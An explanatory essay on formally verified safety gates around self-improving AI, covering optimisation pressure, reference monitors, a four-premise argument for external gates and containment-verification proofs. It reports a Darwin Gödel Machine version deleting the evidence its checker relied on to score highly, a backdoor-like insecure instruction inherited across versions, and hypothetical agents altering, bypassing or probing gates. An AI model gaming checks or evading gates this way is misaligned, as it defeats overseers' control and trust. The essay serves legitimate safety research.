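# Formally verified safety gates for self-improving AI: the argument, its premises and its limits

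## Self-improving systems, safety gates and formal proof

A self-improving system is an AI system that proposes changes to its own weights, code, prompts or tools and then runs with the changes that pass some check. Designers who worry about where a long run of such changes might lead have proposed adding a gate, a separate component that accepts or rejects each change before it takes effect. In the most ambitious version, the gate is an ordinary deterministic program with a mathematical proof that it enforces its rules on every possible input. The idea draws on machine learning, computer security and logic, which do not always use terms in the same way, so the terms need defining first.

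### The self-improvement loop

The loop has four steps. The system proposes a change to itself, a test evaluates the changed version, a rule determines whether to accept it, and the accepted version runs and proposes the next change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the loop differently in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They add a diagnosis step before the proposal and treat acceptance as part of evaluation. In their example, a coding agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent identifies the habit from its records, writes an instruction to run tests first, tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if the results are good.

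Besides an instruction, the same agent might rewrite the rule that selects the past attempts it trains on, or even the procedure it uses to revise such rules. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise that procedure and reuse the result, because an accepted change then alters how the system produces all its later proposals.

Software of this deeper kind already runs in laboratories. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a Python program that combines a task agent, which does the assigned work, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The program can rewrite the code around the underlying language model, but not the model itself. In each round, the experiment's software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that scored well and have few working descendants. The parent writes a modified copy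 of itself, the copy attempts a set of sample tasks, and the software archives the copy with its score.

On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a given paper, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71 over 100 rounds. Part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. In a more informative test, the researchers moved only the evolved meta agent to a new domain, grading olympiad mathematics. Within 50 rounds it produced task agents that scored 0.62 higher than their starting point, whereas the original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. The program had become better at improving programs, partly by writing itself a persistent memory and a tracker of its own performance.

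In the main experiments, the agent could not change the evaluation tasks or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for stability and safety, and they describe letting the agent change them as a promising next step.

Some self-improvement loops run much faster. *Live-SWE-Agent*, a software-repair agent covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), revises its own tools while working, so it may propose a change and start using it within a single job. Accepted changes can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated benchmark tasks led a hyperagent to adopt a standing instruction that weakened the security of the code it wrote. Later versions inherited the instruction, and the insecure code persisted after further rounds on clean tasks.

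### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training, search or planning to favour whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits flaws in a check. Such behaviour can arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose that one candidate change in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test and earns a perfect mark. If candidates are independent, a run of 80 candidates has about an 8% chance of containing such a change, and a run of 5,000 has a better than 99% chance. A loop that keeps high scorers will keep it. Real loops are more likely to find an exploit than this calculation suggests, because each round builds on what scored well before.

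This happened in a small experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the predecessor of hyperagents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set the system to fix a known fault in a language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. An automatic checker gave each new version up to 2 points. One lineage reached the full 2.0 after two modifications without fixing the fault. It had removed the evidence the checker used to detect the fault, despite an instruction to leave that part of the code alone. It outscored a version that had made real progress on the fault, which received 1.67.

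Such cases occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, and they occurred more often when the researchers left the code visible. Similarly, the hidden test tasks in the hyperagents experiments prevented direct leakage but did not rule out gaming of the training score.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and concluded that the quality of the evaluator limits how much any loop can improve. They also cite a finding that when a system is optimised hard enough against a learned reward model, its true quality peaks and then falls while its reward score keeps rising. A safety check is under the same optimisation pressure as a performance test, because once its verdict helps decide which versions are kept, a version that evades the check is as likely to be kept as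 one that complies with it.

### Three things called a safety gate

People use "safety gate" for at least three devices, which differ in what they inspect and when.

A *learned judge* is a trained or prompted model that reads an input, such as a transcript or a proposed code change, and returns a score or verdict. It can run during training, before an action or long afterwards. Chen and colleagues call such evaluators "judges" and reserve "verifier" for those with a guarantee of soundness (defined below).

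An *action gate* checks one outward action, such as a payment or a file write, immediately before it takes effect. It can use the details of the request and any records it keeps of earlier ones. It does not need information about the system's reasons for the action.

An *update gate* inspects a proposed new version of the system before it is installed. It may examine the new code or weights, test results, or an accompanying proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a rudimentary update gate, which admits a version to the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code. This rule keeps out versions that could not improve further, but it does not check safety. An update gate for safety would have to assess everything the new version might later do, which is much harder than judging a single action such as a payment.

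| Device | What it inspects | When |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | Text, behaviour or code, by means of a trained model | At any stage, depending on where designers put it |
| Action gate | One outward action and its details | Just before each action |
| Update gate | A candidate new version of the system | Before installation |

The categories overlap, because "learned judge" describes how a device decides, while the other two names describe what it decides. For example, a company could use a classifier as its action gate. A guarantee about one category does not automatically apply to another. A proof that an action gate enforces a spending limit is no evidence that the next version of the AI is safe to install.

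A verdict also has to be enforced. The *enforcement layer* is the gate together with the process isolation, keys and hardware that make its verdicts binding. The hyperagents ran inside containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and memory, and no general access to outside networks. Installing these enforcement measures did not require a formal proof.

### What formal verification establishes

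Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program, as modelled, meets its specification on every input. A toy example is an action gate for an AI agent that may spend at most $1,000 a day.

The *model* is a mathematical description of the gate. Let *s* be the total spent so far today, starting at zero, and let *a* be the amount of a request, a non-negative whole number of dollars. The gate accepts the request if *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000, and the total then becomes *s* + *a*. Otherwise it rejects the request and *s* stays the same.

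The *specification* is the exact rule to enforce: after every request, *s* ≤ 1,000.

The proof is by induction. The rule holds at the start of the day, when *s* is zero. If it holds before a request, it also holds afterwards, because the gate accepts a request only when the new total is within the limit, and a rejection leaves the total unchanged. So the rule holds after any sequence of requests, no matter how long or how cleverly chosen.

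A *proof checker* is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. People, and now AI systems, make mistakes in long proofs, but a correct checker makes it unnecessary to trust whoever or whatever found the proof.

A tester, by contrast, runs some requests through the gate and infers that it will handle the rest the same way. If the machine stores amounts in 64 bits, there are about 18 quintillion possible amounts for each starting total. Trying them all for one starting total would take more than half a million years at a million tests a second, whereas the induction above covers them in a few lines.

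It covers them only for the model, though. Ordinary machine integers have a largest value, and on many computers a sum that exceeds it wraps round to a negative number. A gate that adds first and compares afterwards could then approve an enormous payment, even though the proof about ideal whole numbers contains no error. A model with 64-bit arithmetic would expose the fault, which is easily fixed by comparing *a* with 1,000 − *s*, a subtraction that cannot overflow. The theorem's value therefore depends on how closely the model matches the real machine.

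The specification has limits of its own. It mentions a daily total and is silent on who receives the money.

### Soundness and completeness

A gate is *sound* if it never accepts anything that violates its specification, and *complete* if it never rejects anything that satisfies it. Three possible rules for the same spending limit, with $700 already spent, illustrate the difference.

| The gate accepts if | $200 | $300 | $400 | Sound | Complete |
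|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the day's total stays within $1,000 | accept | accept | reject | yes | yes |
| the day's total stays within $900 | accept | reject | reject | yes | no |
| this payment alone is within $1,000 | accept | accept | accept | no | yes |

Safety requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. Completeness makes the gate usable. For a spending limit, one rule achieves both. But when a gate must judge arbitrary new programs, no rule that always returns a verdict can be both sound and complete for most questions about how the programs will behave. Designers who insist on soundness must therefore accept that the gate will reject some harmless improvements.

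Chen and colleagues rank evaluators similarly. Proof checkers and type systems, which are sound by construction, rank highest, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. Lower-ranked evaluators are less reliable but can address a wider range of questions. For example, a proof checker can establish whether a total stays under a limit, but not whether a research plan is wise, unless someone first turns "wise" into a formal statement.

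### From the reference monitor to provable guarantees

The idea of a small, provable gatekeeper is older than modern AI. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, presented an expert panel's findings on the problem and dismissed the prevailing method of assurance, which was to hire teams to break in. All the known teams had so far succeeded, but even a failed attempt would not have shown whether a system was secure.

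The panel recommended building around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism.

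- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. Applied to an AI system, this is *complete mediation*: every consequential effect passes through the gate.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of being proved correct.

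The Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the day, met none of these requirements. It confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended the check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was acting on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not tamper-proof either, since attackers had already broken in several times.

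Anderson also split certification into proving that the model is secure and demonstrating that the working system corresponds to the model, two tasks that are still easy to confuse. The concept relied on the assumptions that the computer could correctly identify its users, that the building and communication lines were protected, and that the hardware worked. Everything that must work as assumed for a proof to apply to the running system is now called the *trusted base*.

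Half a century later, researchers proposed much larger versions of the idea for AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence was to build it so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. Formal "guardrails" would limit which actions could occur, and even an AI whose workings nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommended. The AI, rather than people, would then have to find the proofs. The proposal also rests on the strong premise that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely in formal terms, which is easy to accept for a running total of payments but very hard to accept for a society.

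*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes the programme in a general form with three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

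A verified gate around a self-improving system is a more modest project than either of these, and closer to the one of 1972. Its proof covers a short program and the rules it enforces. Proving that a daily total stays under $1,000 doesn't require a model of society or of the AI. But if the harm occurs outside the system, as when a payment funds something dangerous, someone still has to connect that harm to the requests the gate receives. The proof about the gate does not establish that connection.

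## The argument that an external verified gate escapes optimisation pressure

A self-improvement loop tends to keep whatever slips past its checks, so a stricter check may only give the loop something new to exploit. Advocates of verified gates hope to solve this problem by placing the check outside the system, where the loop cannot change it, and proving that it enforces its rules on every input. If the check never makes a mistake in applying those rules, a search cannot find one, however long it runs.

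Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) give one of the fullest versions of this argument in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, which develops the gate they describe, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument is valid, but it depends on four premises, and separating the gate and proving it correct does not establish all of them.

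### An agent with a budget

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that rewrites the scripts it uses to find suppliers, compare prices and place orders. After each batch of tasks, a selection loop keeps the scripts that completed the most purchases. The company sets a budget of $100. To pay for anything, the agent must send a request, spend(*n*), to a gate that runs as a separate program.

This gate works like the earlier $1,000 gate, except that its limit is $100 and it also handles refunds, written as negative amounts. For any integer *n*, it accepts spend(*n*) exactly when *s* + *n* ≤ 100, where *s* is the spending recorded so far. With $70 recorded, the gate accepts a request for $30 and rejects one for $31, whichever version of the tools sent it.

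The agent supplies *n*, but the gate keeps *s* in its own memory. If the agent reported its own past spending, a version that reported too little could buy more, and the loop would keep that version. Real gates need the same division. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a retailer's agent that may grant bulk discounts only to top-tier customers ordering at least 50 items. The gate reads the customer's tier from an identity token that the language model cannot alter. The order quantity comes from the model, so the gate has to treat it as untrusted.

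### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. **Correct.** The gate obeys its specification on every input.
2. **Fixed.** Nothing the system does, and no training signal, alters the gate or its rules.
3. **Complete mediation.** Every consequential effect of the system passes through the gate.
4. **Adequate.** The rules exclude the harms in question.

*Conclusion:* no amount of optimisation enables the system to cause those harms.

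After any number of rounds of self-improvement, the system might attempt an action that would cause one of the harms. By premise 3, the action takes effect only if the gate accepts it. By premise 2, this is still the gate that the designers installed, with the same rules, so anything they proved about it still holds. By premise 1, that gate accepts the action only if it satisfies the specification. By premise 4, no action that satisfies the specification causes such a harm. The gate therefore rejects the action, and the harm does not occur.

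Many harms build up over several actions, so the argument is more exact when stated in terms of histories, meaning whole sequences of effects. Let *S* be the set of histories that satisfy the specification, *H* the set of histories that contain at least one of the harms, and *R*ₖ the set of histories that the *k*-th version of the system can bring about. Premises 1 to 3 give *R*ₖ ⊆ *S* for every *k*. Premise 4 is that *S* and *H* have no members in common, so *R*ₖ and *H* have none in common for any *k*. Optimisation can change which histories a version can reach and which of them it favours, but it can't change *S*.

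The derivation does not depend on the system's intelligence, training or goals, which is why it is attractive for a system whose later versions nobody can foresee.

Proof is a way to secure premise 1 and physical separation is a way to secure premise 2, but the derivation itself requires neither. A gate inside the agent's own program would work equally well if it never changed, but there is little reason to expect that in a program that rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point formally for a program that can come to rewrite any region of its own source. Such a program can rewrite both a safety rule stored there and the evaluator meant to veto the change. Preserving the rule unconditionally therefore "requires an enforcement boundary outside the program".

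That result makes an outside boundary necessary for such programs, but not sufficient, because people can still change an external gate. For instance, if rejected purchases keep causing complaints, the company's staff may raise the limit. The agent's behaviour will then have changed the rules without the agent touching the gate's code.

Premise 2 forbids the loop from using the agent's results to tune the gate, but it allows the loop to use the gate's verdicts to train the agent, for example by marking down tools whose requests often fail. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* makes a similar distinction for critics, the evaluators that score an agent's work. A critic may evolve, perhaps by generating stricter tests, but the agent must not have unconstrained control over the critic's updates.

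The argument also assumes that refusing an action is safe. This is true of a payment, because the money stays where it was, but a moving car still needs a steering command after the gate rejects one. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an enforcement module that replaces a command that breaks the rules with a predefined safe alternative.

### Three ways of optimising against a gate

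According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), once the proposal generator can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of pursuing the intended objective. "Optimize the gate" can mean three things, and each calls for a different defence.

The most direct way around the gate is **changing the gate**. A rewritten purchasing tool might raise the limit of 100 in the gate's settings, or reset *s* to zero. The loop would keep such a tool, because an agent with more money completes more purchases. Premise 2 excludes this.

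**Going round the gate** leaves it intact. For example, a supplier's website might have stored the company's card details, and a new tool might pay with them without sending a spend request. The gate would still work correctly and record $70, but the company would have spent more. Premise 3 rules out such payments.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate the agent can "loosen, bypass, or delete" is "another object of optimization". Even if the agent can do none of these things, it can still find harmful behaviour that satisfies the gate, so the gate is not safe from optimisation.

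Suppose one of the agent's tasks is to obtain contact details for possible customers. A stolen database costs $30 and is more complete than any lawful list. With $70 recorded, the gate receives spend(30) and correctly accepts it. The agent has not altered or avoided anything, it scores well on the task, and the loop keeps the tools that found the seller. Only premise 4 excludes this outcome, and it is false here because the rules limit how much the agent spends but not what it buys.

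Neither separating the gate from the system nor proving it correct can fix rules that permit harmful behaviour. Moving the gate to another machine doesn't change which purchases the rules permit, and a proof that the gate enforces its rules takes those rules as given. In the notation above, *S* and *H* overlap, and a longer search is more likely to reach the overlap wherever harmful behaviour scores well. If the first three premises hold, any harmful behaviour that still passes the gate must lie in this overlap.

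A rule in a commercial gate can easily fail to prevent the harm a company is worried about. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets one named employee issue refunds of less than $500. The rule is written in Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time and cannot describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). Ten refunds of $499 would therefore all pass, for a total of $4,990. The rule is adequate if the company wants to prevent a single large refund, but not if it wants to avoid losing thousands of dollars in a day, even if the gate applies the rule correctly.

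AWS has since added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. The policy engine tracks those events, so developers do not have to build the tracking into the agent or its tools. A company can now write the equivalent of *s* + *n* ≤ 100, but it still has to realise that it needs a running total.

Even a rule about the right quantity can differ from what its writer intended. In AWS's refund example, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless because it makes the rule stricter. A proof that the gate applies the rule as written would not reveal this error, or one that made the rule too permissive.

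Automated analysis can catch some of these errors. AWS's tools can detect a rule that permits every request, or show that an edited rule permits more than the old one. In one of AWS's examples, an added condition looks like a restriction but allows a bulk discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product, which the old rule would have blocked. The analysis flags the change, but a person still has to know whether the company wants it.

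### What determinism contributes

A deterministic gate always returns the same verdict for the same input, which includes everything the gate reads, not just the request. For the spending gate, the input is the pair (*s*, *n*), so spend(40) passes when *s* is 50 and fails when *s* is 70. AWS promises that Cedar will give identical requests the same decision, "regardless of evaluation order or system state", but one of its sample rules compares an order's date with the current time. Under that rule, a refund that passes today could fail next week, so the promise holds only if the time counts as part of the request.

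Because the gate is deterministic, an auditor with its rules and a log of what it read can check each verdict by recomputing it. Dobrin and Chmiel rely on this to detect a compromised gate, since the verdicts of a gate that approves everything will differ from the recomputed ones.

A deterministic gate also removes any benefit from resending a rejected request, because it gives the same request the same answer every time unless *s* has changed. Suppose a spending gate instead accepted an over-limit request 1% of the time, at random. An agent that sent the request 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one approval, and with 500 attempts the chance would be over 99%. The loop would soon favour tools that resend rejected requests.

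However, the argument depends on the gate never giving a wrong approval. A gate that randomly refused some affordable purchases would be a nuisance, but it would still be sound, because an agent that kept trying could obtain only what the rules allow. Being deterministic does not make a gate sound, because a programming error could make it approve the same enormous payment every time.

Because the gate is deterministic, an agent that knows its code and the value of *s* can test millions of requests on a copy without sending any of them. If premises 1 and 4 hold, the agent can learn only where the limits lie, which may even help it plan sensible purchases. If premise 1 fails, the agent can find the faulty verdict privately and exploit it on the first real attempt, so the log will contain no run of suspicious rejections to alert anyone. The same applies if premise 4 fails and the agent is looking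 for a harmful purchase that the rules permit.

Adding randomness would make a gate's individual verdicts harder to predict, but it does not ensure that they are correct. *The Self-Improvement Problem* studies gates that certify whether a proposed change is an improvement, and proves that no deterministic gate can always be right when proposals may depend on its decisions. A randomised gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because running it on every possible sequence of coin flips and taking the majority verdict would yield a deterministic gate that is always right.

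Advocates sometimes claim a similar benefit for determinism in the improvement process itself. ARYA Labs' white paper, Dobrin and Chmiel's *ARYA* (2026), describes the company's self-improvement method as "deterministic by default" and lists reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a score, as a risk of reinforcement learning. But the method's engine by default evolves a population of 30 candidates over 200 generations, potentially up to 6,000 candidates in total. Selection on that scale favours whatever scores well, and being able to repeat the run exactly does not reduce this optimisation pressure.

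### A learned judge in the same place

The company could replace the spending gate with a language model that reads each payment request and the agent's explanation, then approves the request if it appears reasonable and within budget. The company can run this judge on a separate machine, freeze its weights and make it the only route to payment, so premises 2 and 3 can hold as before. The judge can even be deterministic if the company turns off random sampling.

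The learned judge does not satisfy premise 1, because nobody has proved that it rejects every over-limit request. Its verdict also depends on wording as well as on numbers. When *s* is 70, the agent has only one way to ask the arithmetic gate for $40, and that request fails. It can ask the learned judge in thousands of ways, such as an urgent repair, two half-payments, or a purchase that a manager has already approved. Even if the judge always gives the same answer to the same wording, the loop can keep trying new wordings and retain the tools that produce successful ones.

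For gates that judge self-modifications, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) measures this weakness by the false acceptance rate, the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at a given step. A gate has a real chance of never accepting an unsafe change over an unlimited run only if these rates fall fast enough for their sum to remain finite. Any constant rate above zero, even one in a million, makes the sum infinite. The gate must also keep accepting improvements indefinitely, since otherwise it could meet the first condition by rejecting everything. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested eighteen classifiers on a self-improving neural controller, and none met both conditions.

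The learned judge does better on the stolen database, however, because it can read what the $30 is for and refuse, whereas the arithmetic gate checks only the amount. The judge can make mistakes, but it addresses a harm that the spending rule doesn't cover. A company could require approval from both. The judge would then block some harmful purchases, and the gate would keep the recorded total from exceeding $100 however often the judge erred.

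### How advocates defend the premises

Advocates give the most support for premise 2. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that a control in the agent's own address space, the memory that its process can read and write, "is, by construction, reachable by that system". They therefore call for running the control in a separate process, and describe this protection as "architectural rather than probabilistic". Chen and colleagues, who survey this work without a product to promote, similarly warn that once a system can modify itself, "guardrails become part of the modifiable surface". AWS wants its enforcement layer outside the agent because "the LLM's plan is the thing you can't trust".

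ARYA Labs' own account suggests how hard it is to say exactly what premise 2 covers. Under the slogan "You Can't Fire the Safety Guy", Dobrin and Chmiel describe a safety kernel that no component can disable, including the self-improvement engine. But they also list "safety validation" among the things the system can improve about its own improvement process, though they require formal verification of every change to that process. The kernel's authorisation is only one of five stages a proposed change must pass. The others are static analysis, formal verification, a trial in isolation and regression tests. A claim that the kernel is fixed is therefore narrower than a claim that all the safety checks are.

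Advocates' case for premise 3 depends on how the customer installs the gate. AWS made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS promises to intercept every action that an agent takes through the product's gateway, but this does not cover actions that take another route. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) explicitly assume complete mediation, which they call "effect exclusivity". Under that assumption, they aim to rule out forbidden effects "regardless of how the model tries or its capabilities".

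The evidence for premise 1 varies in strength. Moon and Varshney have a machine-checked proof that their software enforces its policy. Dobrin and Chmiel have proved that part of their gate refuses requests when the gate should treat the kernel as unavailable, but they have only tested the code that evaluates the policy. They call their design "necessary but not sufficient" for self-modifying systems, and have not yet built a formal policy that specifies which self-modifications to permit.

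These proposals leave premise 4 to whoever writes the rules. Moon and Varshney count the policy among the things a user must trust, and exclude properties such as truthfulness from their guarantee. Oracle describes a similar gate for cloud operations and acknowledges that the gate depends on the quality and coverage of the policies and on the accuracy of the facts it receives. Wang and colleagues assume the strongest adversary, an AI with "infinite intelligence" and the worst possible intentions. But they also assume from the outset that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, would prevent the harms that threaten society. They add that each set of rules need only cover current and near-future risks, because people can update it. That makes the task easier, but the people writing the rules must still anticipate what such an adversary would do while obeying them.

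## What a proof about the gate guarantees, whatever the AI does

Premise 1, that the gate obeys its specification on every input, is the one a machine-checked proof supports most directly. But the inputs come from a system that rewrites itself, and nobody can predict what a later version will ask for. Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, deals with this by assuming nothing about the AI. The proof covers only the software between the AI and the outside world, which they call the containment layer. In the spending example, that layer is the gate.

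### The AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their code, the AI is a procedure with no body, and its declaration specifies only that it returns an action. The verifier must therefore allow for any action at every step, including those no sensible agent would choose. Specialists call this treatment "havoc".

A *labelled transition system* describes what the layer does with the actions. It has five parts:

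- a set *S* of states that the layer can be in;
- a set *A* of actions that the AI can emit;
- a set *E* of boundary events, which are the effects on the outside world, together with a "no effect" event for rejected actions;
- a starting state *s*₀;
- a transition relation, written *s* —*a*/*e*→ *s*′, which holds when action *a* in state *s* can produce event *e* and leave the layer in state *s*′.

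Every state needs at least one transition for every action, so the layer has a defined response to anything the AI can send. A trace is a sequence of transitions starting from *s*₀, and the havoc traces are those that arise from all possible sequences of actions.

For the $100 spending gate, the state is the recorded total *s*, which starts at 0. The actions are spend(*n*) for every integer *n*, and the events are pay(*n*) and "none". There are two kinds of transition:

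- if *s* + *n* ≤ 100, then *s* —spend(*n*)/pay(*n*)→ *s* + *n*;
- otherwise, *s* —spend(*n*)/none→ *s*.

A policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on single steps. The budget policy requires that the new total *s*′ be at most 100 and that the record change by exactly the amount paid.

The induction for the $1,000 gate also proves the first clause for any sequence of requests, because the total starts at 0, a payment goes through only if the new total is at most 100, and a rejection leaves the total unchanged. Refunds need no separate case, since a negative *n* only lowers the total. The second clause follows directly from the two transitions.

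The first clause guarantees little without the second, because a gate that paid every request and recorded nothing would keep its recorded total at 0 forever. Together, the clauses guarantee that the sum of all pay events, including refunds, equals the recorded total and so can't exceed 100. The proof covers only the gate's own events. If the gate processes a refund, *s* falls, but the proof doesn't establish that a supplier sent the money back.

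This argument depends only on whether each requested number *n* fits the remaining budget, not on who chose it or why. A later version of the AI that plans far better will choose a different sequence of requests, but the proof already covers that sequence. Moon and Varshney treat an AI as any function from the history so far to a next action. They cover an AI that acts at random by fixing its random choices, one outcome at a time.

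Moon and Varshney call a guarantee that holds whatever the AI does "universal" and rank it above two weaker kinds. Empirical guarantees cover only the inputs that someone has tested, and distributional guarantees cover a stated distribution of inputs. They class red-teaming as empirical and alignment training as distributional at best, and argue that no method that acts on the model itself can do better. Their ranking is somewhat one-sided because it compares how many situations the guarantees cover and ignores what they guarantee. Certainty about a budget doesn't replace partial confidence that the AI is honest, and Moon and Varshney recommend using both verified gates and methods that act on the model.

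### From the model to the program

The spending proof concerns a two-line model. A real program may store its data differently, keep logs and handle errors, which would complicate a direct proof. Moon and Varshney therefore prove that a simple abstract model, *M*, obeys the policy, and then prove that every step of the implementation, *I*, corresponds to a step that *M* could have taken. This second part is called refinement.

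Refinement needs one relation that matches states of *M* to states of *I* and another that matches their events. Three conditions must hold.

- **R1, initial states.** The two starting states match.
- **R2, step simulation.** Whenever two states match and *I* can take a step on some action, *M* can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, and the resulting states match.
- **R3, safety preservation.** For every such pair of steps, if the step of *M* satisfies its policy Π_M, then the step of *I* satisfies its policy Π_I.

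Suppose the spending program stores the remaining budget *r* instead of the total spent. It starts with *r* = 100, accepts spend(*n*) when *n* ≤ *r*, and then subtracts *n* from *r*. Let *s* match *r* when *r* = 100 − *s*, and let each event match the event with the same name. R1 holds because 100 = 100 − 0. R2 holds because *n* ≤ *r* is the same condition as *s* + *n* ≤ 100, so the model and the program accept the same requests. After they accept one, the states still match because *r* − *n* = 100 − (*s* + *n*). R3 holds because *s* ≤ 100 means *r* ≥ 0, and the record still changes by exactly the amount paid.

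A faulty program fails one of the conditions. For example, the 64-bit sum in the earlier gate can wrap round, so with $70 recorded and an enormous request, the program pays but the model rejects. If the description of *I* includes 64-bit arithmetic, R2 fails because the model has no matching step, and nobody can complete the proof.

The soundness theorem combines the two parts. If every havoc trace of *M* satisfies Π_M at every step, and *I* refines *M*, then every trace of *I* satisfies Π_I at every step, whichever AI supplies the actions.

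To prove it, let *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the actions in any trace that any AI produces with *I*. By R1, the starting states match. If the states match before action *aᵢ*, then by R2 the model has a step on *aᵢ* with a matching event, and the states match afterwards. By induction, these steps form a trace of *M* with exactly the same actions. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so Π_M holds at each step of this trace. By R3, Π_I then holds at each step of the original trace.

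Moon and Varshney conclude that a more capable AI can't defeat a verified layer through the actions the proof covers. It would need a mismatch between the proof and the running system, or a gap in the policy. This is correct as a statement about the theorem, but a more capable AI may also be better at finding mismatches and gaps, so the theorem's assumptions could be more likely to fail. One of those assumptions is complete mediation, which means that every external effect corresponds to an event in the model. Without it, the result doesn't apply to the outside world.

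The theorem concerns soundness only: if the abstract model allows a rejection at any point, a layer that rejects everything refines it.

### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph, in which the nodes are steps in the work and the labelled edges determine which step comes next. A dispatch loop runs the current node, then follows the edge whose label matches the action the node emits.

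They verified this loop for an interface with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only under a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run for at most a fixed number of steps.

Proofs of this kind have usually taken months of specialist work, so Moon and Varshney had language models write them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the models and the proofs. Dafny rejects mistaken proofs, so they do no harm here. A worthless specification is more dangerous, and an AI that can read the code may write one that only describes what the code already does. The step that derived the safety property therefore had no access to the implementation, which removes one source of worthless specifications but not all of them.

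The pipeline processed two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that looks up documents before answering, in four runs altogether. Dafny verified every final proof obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the dispatch loop. Finding the proofs took far more computation, 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens a run. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

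The guarantee depends on a trusted base with five parts:

- the policy;
- the relations that match the model's states and events with the program's;
- complete mediation;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into an action of the right type;
- the Dafny verifier and compiler.

The formal model does not cover the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, so these must also be trusted. The AI, its prompts and its training are not in the trusted base, which is the point of the method. Even a short policy leaves something to trust. For example, the proved condition on file reads is that the path begins with the workspace folder's path, but the operating system determines which file that path leads to.

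PocketFlow is a small test case, and Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next step. A framework's size may matter less than how much its interface lets the agent do. If one permitted action is "run this shell command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little.

### Why Rice's theorem does not block an action gate

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of programs for every program. "Will this agent ever try to overspend?" is such a question, so the theorem seems to rule out any proof that covers an arbitrary AI.

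Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and may let it run only if it will never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. One example program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. More generally, a program can simulate any computation and open the safe if the computation halts. A gatekeeper who could recognise every safe program could therefore tell which computations never halt, and no algorithm can do that.

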